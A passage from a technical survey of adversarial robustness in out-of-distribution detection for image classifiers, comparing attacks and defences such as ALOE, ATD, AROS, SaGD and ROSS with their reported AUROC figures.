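| Outlier exposure | 98.5 / 25.1 | 87.7 / 2.9 | 99.9 / 96.1 |

Outlier exposure was the best of the four on unaltered images, but on CIFAR it did badly once the images were altered. Its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 4.5% to almost 100%. Training on real outliers evidently taught the network to be unsure about those images but not about slightly altered versions of similar ones.

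The road-sign detectors held up much better at this limit, perhaps because signs are simple and vary little. At 4/255, outlier exposure still had an AUROC of 66.9% on road signs, while the other three methods were below 8%. On CIFAR-10, all four were below 2%. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but the drops on CIFAR are far too large to be due to chance.

A detector that is accurate on near-OOD inputs can still fail on adversarial ones. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) reports a test with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and 128 altered CIFAR-10 images as the OOD data. When the images were altered by up to 1/255, the AUROC fell from 94.3% to 27.5% with MSP and from 98.0% to 41.3% with the Mahalanobis score. Relative Mahalanobis fell less, from 97.1% to 71.8%, but that advantage may not last under larger changes. When Azizmalayeri and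 colleagues altered OOD images by up to 4/255, relative Mahalanobis on a CIFAR-10 transformer had an AUROC of 49.3%, compared with 57.1% for the plain Mahalanobis score.

### Earlier detectors at 8/255

Azizmalayeri and colleagues re-tested standard detectors and published defences at the larger limit of 8/255. The next table shows some of their results for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD datasets. ALOE is a defence by Chen and colleagues that trains on altered images.

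| Detector | Unaltered (%) | ID altered (%) | OOD altered (%) | Both altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN on embeddings | 97.1 | 47.3 | 42.5 | 26.6 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| Vision transformer, MSP | 97.5 | 44.8 | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| ALOE, MSP | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |

With both groups altered, none of the earlier methods reached an AUROC of 50%. The best, a classifier trained on altered images, reached 41.5%.

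The two transformer rows show why a test should also alter the ID and OOD images separately. Detection with the Mahalanobis score worsened more when the ID images changed, while detection with MSP worsened more when the OOD images changed. This is likely because an embedding must be typical in every direction to get a low Mahalanobis distance, so pushing an ID embedding out of its cluster is easier than bringing an OOD embedding in. An OOD image only has to resemble one class strongly to get a high MSP.

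ALOE's results also depended heavily on the test. Chen and colleagues measured a robust AUROC of 91.3% with perturbations limited to 1/255 and 75.5% at 4/255, while Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured 37.3% at 4/255. The limit alone does not explain these differences, because Azizmalayeri and colleagues also trained ALOE to resist larger changes, which lowers performance on unaltered images, and used different OOD datasets.

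Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, tested post-hoc scores on CIFAR-10 by attacking ID and OOD images separately. Each table cell gives the AUROC with ID images attacked, then with OOD images attacked.

| Detector | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 68.4 / 57.8 | 48.7 / 25.1 | 27.9 / 3.8 |
| Energy | 72.3 / 55.2 | 51.2 / 22.9 | 20.8 / 3.2 |
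| ODIN | 69.1 / 52.6 | 50.4 / 25.9 | 24.8 / 5.6 |
| fDBD | 76.2 / 69.5 | 58.9 / 43.5 | 35.5 / 17.9 |

The failures at 8/255 therefore don't depend on the harsher two-sided test. fDBD, the decision-boundary score, did best throughout but was still far below chance at 8/255.

### VOS under attack

VOS trains the network to reject sampled embeddings just outside each class, but this does not limit how far a small change in the pixels can move an embedding. In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) attacked the VOS score by altering the pixels of both ID and OOD images by up to 8/255. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the AUROC fell from 87.9% to 4.2%, and AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, reduced it to 0.0%.

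They also tested the detector on images with random noise instead of an attack, and the AUROC was 56.2%. The noise follows a separate benchmark, so its size is not directly comparable with $\epsilon$. But the result fits the argument about chance, since noise mostly erases the difference between the groups, while an attack reverses their order.

VOS did no better on larger images. With ImageNet as the ID data and a limit of 4/255, the attack reduced its AUROC on five OOD datasets from between 86.7% and 94.5% to between 0.0% and 2.7%. On the same CIFAR pair, the AUROC of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with the Mahalanobis score fell from 88.5% to 4.3%, almost exactly as far as that of VOS, so the virtual outliers added no measurable robustness.

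### Whether an altered ID image should count as OOD

Suppose someone alters a photograph of a cat so that the classifier labels it a dog. Chen and colleagues count the altered photograph as in-distribution because it still shows a cat, so a robust detector should accept it. But a user who wants to avoid acting on wrong labels would prefer the detector to flag it.

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) distinguish attacks on the classifier from attacks on the detector and test the former. They altered ID images until the classifier mislabelled them, then measured how well 16 post-hoc detectors flagged the altered images. The table gives some AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet under two attacks. The first could change each pixel by up to 4/255, and the second looked for the smallest change that would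 alter the label.

| Detector | Attack up to 4/255 (%) | Smallest change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.95 | 49.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.2 | 65.1 |
| k-NN | 55.7 | 58.1 |
| MSP | 4.1 | 60.8 |
| Energy | 0.1 | 63.8 |

The first attack probably kept changing the images until the network was very confident in the wrong class, which would give them more in-distribution MSP and energy scores than ordinary photographs. The Mahalanobis score still detected almost all of them because their embeddings were unusual. The second attack stops near the boundary between two classes, where the Mahalanobis score was no better than guessing.

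Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the 99.95% would be a failure, because the detector would be rejecting photographs of known objects. The 99.95% is also not evidence that the Mahalanobis score is robust to attacks on the score itself. The transformer's 0.0% came from attacking that score directly.

Neither side's evidence for its definition settles the question. Chen and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images by 1/255 to fool the classifier. At a threshold that would flag 5% of unaltered images, various detectors flagged only 4% to 13% of the altered ones. This shows how those detectors treat images with such small changes, but not whether they should flag them. Lorenz and colleagues propose that an adversarial image is one that changes which regions the classifier relies on, but the attack that made the smallest changes often changed the label while leaving those regions almost the same.

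The choice depends on what happens after the detector rejects an input. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, object that treating altered ID images as OOD causes many unnecessary alarms. Those alarms may be acceptable if a person reviews every rejected image, but they are not if rejection means that a car ignores a stop sign.

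### Evidence on k-NN scores

None of these studies tests the label-smoothed k-NN detector of Bahri and colleagues, and its robust AUROC may never have been measured. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who tested k-NN scores on three networks trained on CIFAR-10 without altered images. A standard attack at 8/255 lowered the average AUROC from 96.6% to 78.5% on a contrastively trained network, from 88.4% to 76.9% on a CIDER network, and from 96.1% to 72.0% on a network that combines spherical and hyperbolic embeddings. The contrastive network's FPR95 rose from 18.1% to 77.5%.

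These drops are smaller than the others at 8/255, perhaps because the attacks came from a toolbox for attacking classifiers and did not target the k-NN distance. In the same test, the Mahalanobis score fell only from 96.8% to 73.6%, but attacks aimed at that score have reduced it to nearly zero. An attack on the k-NN distance itself would probably lower the k-NN score much further.

There is no clear reason to expect label smoothing to make a detector more robust to adversarial inputs. It makes the clusters of ID embeddings smaller, so an altered OOD input may be less likely to land inside one, but an ID input may also need less change to fall outside. Robustness depends on how far a small pixel change moves an embedding compared with the gap between ID and OOD embeddings, which label smoothing does not directly control.

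### What a credible robustness report contains

A report should give the AUROC on unaltered images and, at several values of $\epsilon$, the AUROC with only the ID images altered, only the OOD images altered, and both altered. It should also state whether altered ID images count as ID. If the AUROC is still high when $\epsilon$ is very large, the attack is probably faulty, since a large enough change can turn one image into another.

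The attack should target the detector's complete score. Chen and colleagues left a preprocessing step out of their attack on the Mahalanobis score, so that detector's true robustness could be even lower. Testers should also show that adding steps to the attack does no more damage. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that 10 steps were enough to test two defences, but that their own, ATD, needed 50. For the same reason, Lorenz and colleagues advise against relying on single-step attacks.

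Images altered to fool a different network are a weak main test of a detector, but they are a useful check on a direct attack. When both groups of images were altered this way, ATD kept an AUROC of at least 86.5%, while a direct attack lowered it to 69.3%. If the images made for another network had lowered the AUROC more than the direct attack did, that would have suggested the direct attack was not working properly.

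The report should also give error rates at a fixed threshold, set on unaltered ID images as it would be in use. In the earlier example with normal distributions, a threshold that accepts 95% of unaltered ID inputs also accepts 36% of unaltered OOD inputs and 87% of altered ones, and it rejects 44% of altered ID inputs. Resetting the threshold to accept 95% of altered ID inputs would hide those rejections and raise the share of altered OOD inputs accepted to 99.6%.

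Results should be reported separately for each OOD dataset, as in ordinary tests. Mirzaei and Mathis say their results differ from earlier ones partly because the earlier averages included handwritten digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-100 alone, they measured a robust AUROC of 37.1% for ATD at the same limit of 8/255.

Some methods can also calculate a guaranteed minimum AUROC that holds against any attack within the limit. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) reports AUROC under attack and this guaranteed minimum for digit classifiers tested on altered images of clothing. An earlier defence, ACET, had an AUROC of 91.3% under attack but a guarantee of 0.0%. One version of the paper's own method had 92.0% under attack and a guarantee of 48.8%. The two performed almost equally under attack, but only the second is certain to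 keep an AUROC of at least 48.8% against a stronger attack within the limit.

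## Defending a detector against adversarial inputs

The main defence against adversarial inputs is adversarial training, which means training the network on such inputs. At each step, an attack alters the current batch of images to raise the network's loss as much as it can, and the network then learns from the altered images. In OOD detection, an attacker can alter both ID and OOD inputs, so the designer of a defence also has to choose what to use as OOD inputs during training.

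### ALOE: altering training images and outliers

ALOE, the defence of Chen and colleagues, is outlier exposure with an attack inside each term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,-\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x'+\delta)\Big]$$

The first maximum is over changes that make the true class less likely, and the second is over changes that make the output on an outlier less uniform. No change may exceed $\epsilon$.

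Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds these maxima approximately. It starts from a random change within the limit, moves every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and brings any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. Azizmalayeri and colleagues test with ten steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255. Training with ten attack steps per batch takes about eleven times as much computation as training without them.

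In their tests with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and MSP as the score, a classifier trained only on altered ID images had an AUROC of 17.4% when the attack altered both the ID and OOD test images. Adding unaltered outliers to the training data raised it to 28.5%, and altering those outliers too, as ALOE does, raised it only to 28.7%. ALOE had a clear advantage when the attack altered only the ID images (66.4% against 54.4%).

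### ATD: generated outliers that nobody alters

Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that ALOE works only if its training outliers resemble the OOD inputs it will meet, which they usually don't. Their own defence, ATD, therefore adds generated outliers. Like OpenGAN, it trains a generator and a discriminator on embeddings and uses the discriminator as the detector. The embeddings come from an encoder $g$, which is an adversarially trained classifier without its last layer. The objective is

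$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\Big[\log\min_{\delta}D(g(x+\delta))\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[\log\big(1-\max_{\delta}D(g(x'+\delta))\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\log(1-D(G(u)))\big]$$

where $D$ is the estimated probability that an input is ID and $G(u)$ is an embedding generated from random noise $u$. The attack makes ID images look OOD and real outliers, which are photographs of food, look ID. It leaves the generated embeddings alone. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.5.

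Azizmalayeri and colleagues give two reasons for this. The generator is already trained to fool the discriminator, so its embeddings are adversarial without further change. The generated embeddings also keep changing during training, so a discriminator that has to resist attacks on them may have no stable solution to learn.

They illustrate the second reason with points in a plane. The ID points and real outliers stayed fixed, while the generated points were redrawn at random in every epoch. Altering the ID points in training pushed the boundary away from them, though less on the side where the real outliers lay. Altering the real outliers pulled the boundary in on that side, which protected the outliers but made the detector less robust to altered ID points. Altering the generated points gave no such protection. When both ID points and real outliers were altered, as in ATD, the margin was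 widest in directions without real outliers.

In an experiment on images, altering the generated outliers had little effect. It lowered the robust AUROC of a version of ATD without an encoder from 56.0% to 54.6%. The encoder mattered far more, as the robust AUROC was 2.9% with an ordinarily trained one.

The full ATD method had a robust AUROC of 69.3% on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD datasets, when both in-distribution and OOD inputs were altered by up to 8/255. The best earlier method had 41.5%. On CIFAR-100, ATD had 55.3% and the best earlier method had 36.3%.

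### Why similar classes and attacks compound

Mirzaei and Mathis measured a robust AUROC of only 37.1% for ATD when CIFAR-100 alone was the OOD data. Its AUROC on unaltered images was 82.0%, compared with 94.3% in the original test.

A rough calculation suggests these two drops are connected. Suppose ID and OOD scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. An AUROC of 94.3% then means their averages are 2.24 apart, and 69.3% means 0.71, so the attack narrows the gap by 1.52. The gap for CIFAR-100 starts at only 1.29, so the same attack would reverse the order of the averages and leave an AUROC of about 44%. Near-OOD inputs start with a smaller gap, so an attack of the same strength does more harm.

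The measured 37.1% is even lower, probably in part because the later attack was stronger. It used 1,000 steps from ten starting points, while the original attack used 100 steps from one. ATD also fell to 39.0% on images of house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 images, so similarity between classes isn't the only difficulty.

*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) generates whole outlier images with CLIP and a diffusion model, then trains on altered versions of them. Its outliers are more varied, but in the same tests its robust AUROC was still only 37.8% on CIFAR-100 and 38.2% on house numbers, compared with 85.1% on one set of scenes.

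### AROS: returning a disturbed embedding to a stable point

Mirzaei and Mathis presented AROS at the ICLR conference in 2025. It trains on altered ID images but never on altered outliers, and tries to cancel whatever disturbance remains in the embedding. It has four parts:

1. **Encoder.** AROS trains a classifier on altered ID images and removes its last layer.
2. **Fake embeddings.** It fits a Gaussian to the embeddings of each class and samples points that are less likely than 99.9% of the training embeddings, much as VOS does.
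3. **Stable layer.** The embedding becomes the starting point $z(0)$ of a differential equation, $dz/dt = h(z)$, in which a small network $h$ sets the direction and speed of movement. A numerical solver follows the movement until time 5.
4. **Orthogonal output layer.** Two outputs separate ID embeddings from fake ones. Their weight vectors have length one and are perpendicular, so the layer cannot magnify a small disturbance by using large weights. The probability of "fake" is the OOD score.

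Movement stops at a stable point $z^*$, so $h(z^*)=0$, and nearby points return to it. In one dimension, $dz/dt = -(z-3)$ has a stable point at 3. If an attack moves the starting point from 3 to 3.5, the disturbance shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.003 by time 5. With the opposite sign, $dz/dt = z-3$, the disturbance would grow to about 74 by then.

With many dimensions, the test uses the matrix $A$ of derivatives of $h$ at the stable point. Small disturbances die out if every eigenvalue of $A$ has a negative real part. Eigenvalues are expensive to control during training, so AROS uses a simpler condition that implies this. Every diagonal entry $a_{ii}$ must be negative and larger in size than all the other entries in its row together. In other words, each coordinate pulls itself back more strongly than the others can push it away. For example,

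$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 1 \\ 0.5 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

satisfies the condition, and its eigenvalues are −1.6 and −3.4.

The training loss adds three penalties to the usual cross-entropy:

$$\gamma_1\|h(z)\| + \gamma_2\exp\Big(\sum_i a_{ii}\Big) + \gamma_3\exp\Big(\sum_i\Big(\sum_{j\neq i}|a_{ij}| - |a_{ii}|\Big)\Big)$$

The first keeps embeddings close to points where movement stops, and the other two favour the condition on $A$. (Mirzaei and Mathis print a minus sign before the sum in the second penalty. That would reward positive diagonal entries, whereas their explanation calls for negative ones.)

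The penalties do not guarantee stability. They sum over all the rows, so a strong row can make up for a weak one, and they apply only at the training embeddings. Even a perfectly stable layer would correct only limited disturbances. If an attack moves an ID embedding far enough, the embedding flows to a stable point for OOD inputs.

### What produces the gain

Mirzaei and Mathis altered both groups of images by up to 8/255. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, before and after the attack. SODEF is an earlier classifier that has a similar stable layer but uses no outliers. Here it is combined with OpenMax, a post-hoc score that recalibrates the logits.

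| Detector | CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 as OOD | CIFAR-100 as ID, CIFAR-10 as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary training | 87.9 / 0.0 | 75.4 / 0.2 |
| ALOE | 78.8 / 16.1 | 43.6 / 1.3 |
| ATD | 82.0 / 37.1 | 57.5 / 12.1 |
| RODEO | 75.6 / 37.8 | 61.5 / 29.0 |
| SODEF with OpenMax | 82.8 / 65.3 | 66.3 / 56.6 |
| AROS | 88.2 / 80.1 | 74.3 / 67.0 |

On the first pair, the attack raised AROS's FPR95 from 39.3% to 45.2%. Mirzaei and Mathis then replaced one part of AROS at a time, using the same pair.

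| Version of AROS | Unaltered (%) | Both altered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.2 | 80.1 |
| Cross-entropy without the stability penalties | 81.4 | 17.6 |
| Ordinarily trained encoder | 90.1 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary output layer | 85.6 | 67.3 |
| Gaussian noise in place of the fake embeddings | 85.3 | 76.5 |
| Real food photographs added | 90.4 | 81.6 |

The stability penalties account for 62.5 points and the careful placement of outliers for 3.6. Every version trains on real or artificial outliers because the output layer needs a second class, so the experiment doesn't measure performance without them. But SODEF reached 65.3% without outliers, which also suggests that the stable layer accounts for most of the robustness. Placement mattered more on house numbers, where training with fake embeddings gave 86.4% and training with noise gave 78.1%. Fake embeddings that overlapped the ID data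 were much worse than noise. When AROS kept any point below the median likelihood of the training embeddings, its robust AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell to 53.0%.

Mirzaei and Mathis argue theoretically for placing training outliers close to the ID data. Suppose ID inputs lie between 0 and 9 on a line, OOD inputs lie between 11 and 20, and an attacker can move any input by 1. Only a threshold at 10 makes no mistakes. If the training outliers start at 11, robust training has to find that threshold. If they start at 14, any threshold from 10 to 13 makes no mistakes in training. With the threshold at 13, the attacker can get every OOD input below 14 accepted, which is a third of them. The argument is sound for this example, but the 3.6-point difference on CIFAR-100 suggests that something else limits the detector there.

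### Does the stable layer hide gradients?

PGD uses gradients to find damaging changes to an input. If a defence makes the gradients vanish or point the wrong way, the attack fails even though such changes exist. This is a particular concern for networks built on differential equations. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) designed such a network for classification and proved that its layers were stable. Without adversarial training, it correctly classified 62.4% of CIFAR-10 images under a 20-step PGD attack at about 8/255, compared with 45.2% for a standard network with adversarial training.

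They then traced much of this apparent robustness to solvers that adapt their step size to each input, which disrupted the gradients that PGD relies on. An attack using a loss that gives more reliable gradients still worked, and so did one that uses no gradients. The stability proof was correct, but it did not imply the robustness that PGD had measured.

AROS uses a fifth-order Runge-Kutta solver, which could be either a fixed-step solver or an adaptive one such as DOPRI5. Huang and colleagues found that DOPRI5 and other adaptive solvers hide gradients, but the description of AROS's solver is too general to show whether it does the same.

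Some of the evidence is reassuring. AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that includes one based on random search, lowered AROS's AUROC on CIFAR-100 only to 78.9%, and an adaptive version lowered it to 76.4%. With perturbations limited to 16/255, images altered to fool other networks left its AUROC at 82.3% or higher, while a direct attack lowered it to 70.3%. If the gradients were heavily obscured, the direct attack might well have been weaker than the transferred ones.

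AROS's result with an ordinarily trained encoder is harder to explain. The stable layer receives only the embedding, so it cannot distinguish an embedding typical of an OOD image from a similar one produced by an altered ID image. Attacks of the same size reduced the Mahalanobis score on an ordinary network to 4.3%, which shows that they can move such embeddings a long way. Yet AROS kept an AUROC of 56.7% with this encoder. Either the stable layer is insensitive to the directions in which attacks can move embeddings, or PGD failed to find changes that would have worked.

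A tester could bypass the stable layer by using only the encoder's gradients to alter an ID image until its embedding matches that of an OOD image that AROS flags. If the two embeddings are the same, the rest of AROS must give them the same score. An independent group should run this test, since Mirzaei and Mathis measured all the figures for AROS themselves and no one else seems to have published a re-evaluation.

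### Guarantees from interval bounds

A guaranteed minimum AUROC holds for every permitted change to the input, unlike an AUROC measured on particular attacks. One way to compute it is interval bound propagation, which calculates lower and upper limits for each activation, layer by layer.

A neuron that computes $\max(0,\, 2x_1 - 3x_2)$ outputs 0.4 for the inputs $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.2$. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the weighted sum is highest at $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, where it is 0.9. It is lowest at $x_1 = 0.4$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, where it is −0.1, so the neuron outputs 0. The output therefore stays between 0 and 0.9 for any change the attacker can make. The next layer repeats the calculation with these limits, and so on up to the logits.

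The limits are always valid but can be very loose, because they ignore how neurons vary together. If two neurons both output $x_1$, their difference is always zero, but their separate intervals allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. This slack builds up from layer to layer, so the final limits for a deep network with ordinary training are usually too wide to be useful.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* therefore uses the limits in training. For an outlier, it computes an upper limit on the network's confidence over all permitted changes, and the loss penalizes a high limit. Some outliers resemble ID images so closely that guaranteeing low confidence on them would also lower confidence on the ID images, so the method can apply the upper limit only to the easier outliers in each batch.

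Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2022) separate the guarantee from the classifier in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. Their method, ProoD, trains a small discriminator with interval bounds to estimate the probability $d(x)$ that an input is ID. It then combines this with the class probabilities $q_k(x)$ of a separate classifier:

$$p_k(x) = d(x)\,q_k(x) + \frac{1-d(x)}{K}, \qquad \max_k p_k(x) \le \frac{1}{K} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)d(x)$$

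If $d$ provably stays below 0.3 for an OOD image, then with ten classes the confidence stays below 0.37, even if the attacker has full control over the classifier's output. Combining the discriminator with the classifier never changes which class is most probable, so the classifier keeps its accuracy. However, the discriminator still needs real outliers for training. A guarantee that $d$ stays below 0.9 would also be of little use, because it would allow a confidence of 0.91.

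Both methods guarantee a minimum AUROC by comparing unaltered ID images with the worst case for each OOD image. The guarantee covers attacks that make an OOD image look familiar, but not attacks that make an ID image, such as a real stop sign, look unfamiliar. It also holds only for the OOD images tested and for perturbations no larger than the chosen $\epsilon$.

The stability theorem behind AROS guarantees that sufficiently small disturbances of an embedding die out, but it doesn't specify how small a change to the pixels must be for the detector to be safe. The 80.1% is a measured result, so a better attack could lower it.

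### A defence that smooths the training loss

SaGD, a 2025 defence by Li and colleagues, uses no outliers. It trains on altered ID images, arranges their embeddings on a sphere and in a hyperbolic space, and scores new inputs by k-NN distance. Adversarial training tends to make the loss very sensitive to small changes in the weights, which hinders learning. SaGD counters this with sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step it finds a small change in the weights that raises the loss as much as possible, computes the gradient at the changed weights, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours solutions where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

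With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, SaGD had an average AUROC of 94.8% over unaltered images and five attacks, compared with 87.4% for ATD. The average FPR95 was 27.7% for SaGD and 42.6% for ATD. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the average AUROC was 87.6% for SaGD and 77.4% for ATD.

The attacks came from the same classifier toolbox as those on k-NN scores described earlier, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a detector withstands attacks aimed at it. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, PGD raised the AUROC of SaGD from 87.3% to 88.1%, and one attack left ATD's results the same as on unaltered images. The results therefore aren't comparable with those for ATD or AROS above. The six OOD datasets also didn't include the other CIFAR set.

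The sharpness-aware step mostly helped on unaltered images, where it cut FPR95 from 30.3% to 22.5% on CIFAR-10. Under PGD attack, AUROC was 94.7% with or without it.

*TriScore* (2026) found that an attack's success depended heavily on how it balanced changing the predicted class against avoiding detection. The paper tested a post-hoc detector at a threshold that flags 5% of ID inputs. On one transformer, an attack designed only to change the class left 16.3% of inputs both misclassified and undetected. Giving some weight to avoiding detection raised that share to 99.3%, but too much weight lowered it to 21.6%, presumably because the attack then often failed to change the class. With the best balance, the attack succeeded on 86% to 99% of inputs across four networks.

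### A defence that averages over noise

Retraining is not always possible. ROSS, which Stoica and colleagues published in May 2026, works on a finished network. It adds random noise to an input 25 times, scores each copy with an existing detector, and computes the median $m$ of the scores and their typical deviation $s$ from it. In ROSS, higher scores mean more familiar inputs. The final score is

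$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(c, m) + \max(0, m-c)\Big(1+\frac{0.05}{s}\Big)$$

where $c$ is the value that 95% of held-out ID images exceed. Suppose $c = 0.6$. An input with a median of 0.8 gets a final score of 1.8 if its scores barely vary ($s = 0.01$) and 0.9 if they vary more ($s = 0.1$). An input with a median of 0.5 keeps that score however stable it is. The threshold matters because some far-OOD inputs have scores that are low but very steady.

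At an attack strength of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ROSS raised fDBD's AUROC from 35.5% to 59.1% when the attack altered ID images, and from 17.9% to 58.8% when it altered OOD images. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 11.0% to 42.6% for altered ID images and from 11.0% to 44.7% for altered OOD images. These are large improvements, but the CIFAR-100 results are still below chance (50%).

The attacks followed the gradient of the original score, without the noise. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS itself at 4/255 with five noisy copies, and report that this did about 3 points less damage. They did not alter both groups at once, so ROSS has not been tested the way AROS and ATD were.

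In principle, a median over noisy copies can come with a guarantee, but it would be useless against changes of 8/255 per pixel value. The guarantee depends on the Euclidean length of the whole change relative to the noise level, which is 0.1 here. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, more than 17 times the noise level. At 1/255 the ratio is 2.2, which might allow a weak guarantee with many more copies.

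### The price on unaltered inputs

In ROSS, the noise level sets the trade-off between detection performance on ordinary inputs and on adversarial ones. The table gives the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 with GEN as the original score and attacks at 8/255.

| Noise level | Unaltered (%) | ID altered (%) | OOD altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 44.8 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 54.9 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 (default) | 84.7 | 56.9 | 54.3 |
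| 0.25 | 58.8 | 55.8 | 50.5 |

The default setting lowers AUROC by 6.4 points compared with the lowest noise level and raises FPR95 from 32.2% to 45.8%, although Stoica and colleagues call the loss minimal. A noise level of 0.05 harms detection much less and keeps most of the protection when the attack alters ID images. The extra computing time is small, at 11.4 milliseconds per image compared with 9.6 for plain MSP, because a graphics processor can score the noisy copies together.

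The defences that retrain the network differ more in how much they worsen detection on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, ALOE was 9 points below ordinary MSP and ATD was 6 points below, while AROS was no worse. On ImageNet, however, AROS had a lower AUROC than VOS, which has no defence, on textures (78.3% against 86.7%), plants (84.6% against 94.5%) and scenes (76.2% against 90.2%). On CIFAR-10, SaGD was within half a point of the same network without adversarial training.

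A stronger encoder can recover some of the performance lost on unaltered images, but it can also reduce robustness. With a vision transformer adversarially pretrained on ImageNet, AROS's score rose from 88.2% to 94.3% on unaltered CIFAR images and fell from 80.1% to 71.6% under attack.

Adversarial training also lowers classification accuracy, typically by more than 10%, according to Huang and colleagues. ATD and AROS give only an OOD score, so a user could run them beside an ordinary classifier and keep its accuracy. But the classifier would be unprotected, and an attacker could change the label it assigns to an ID image without fooling the detector. Training AROS takes about 30 hours for CIFAR-10 and 430 hours for ImageNet on a single graphics processor.

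Despite this drawback, AROS may still be useful to someone who expects no attacker. Mirzaei and Mathis tested the detectors on CIFAR images with 15 kinds of ordinary damage, such as noise, blur and fog. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, AROS had an average AUROC of 81.8% and VOS had 72.5%. The gap was widest with frost, where AROS had 84.0% and VOS had 54.1%.
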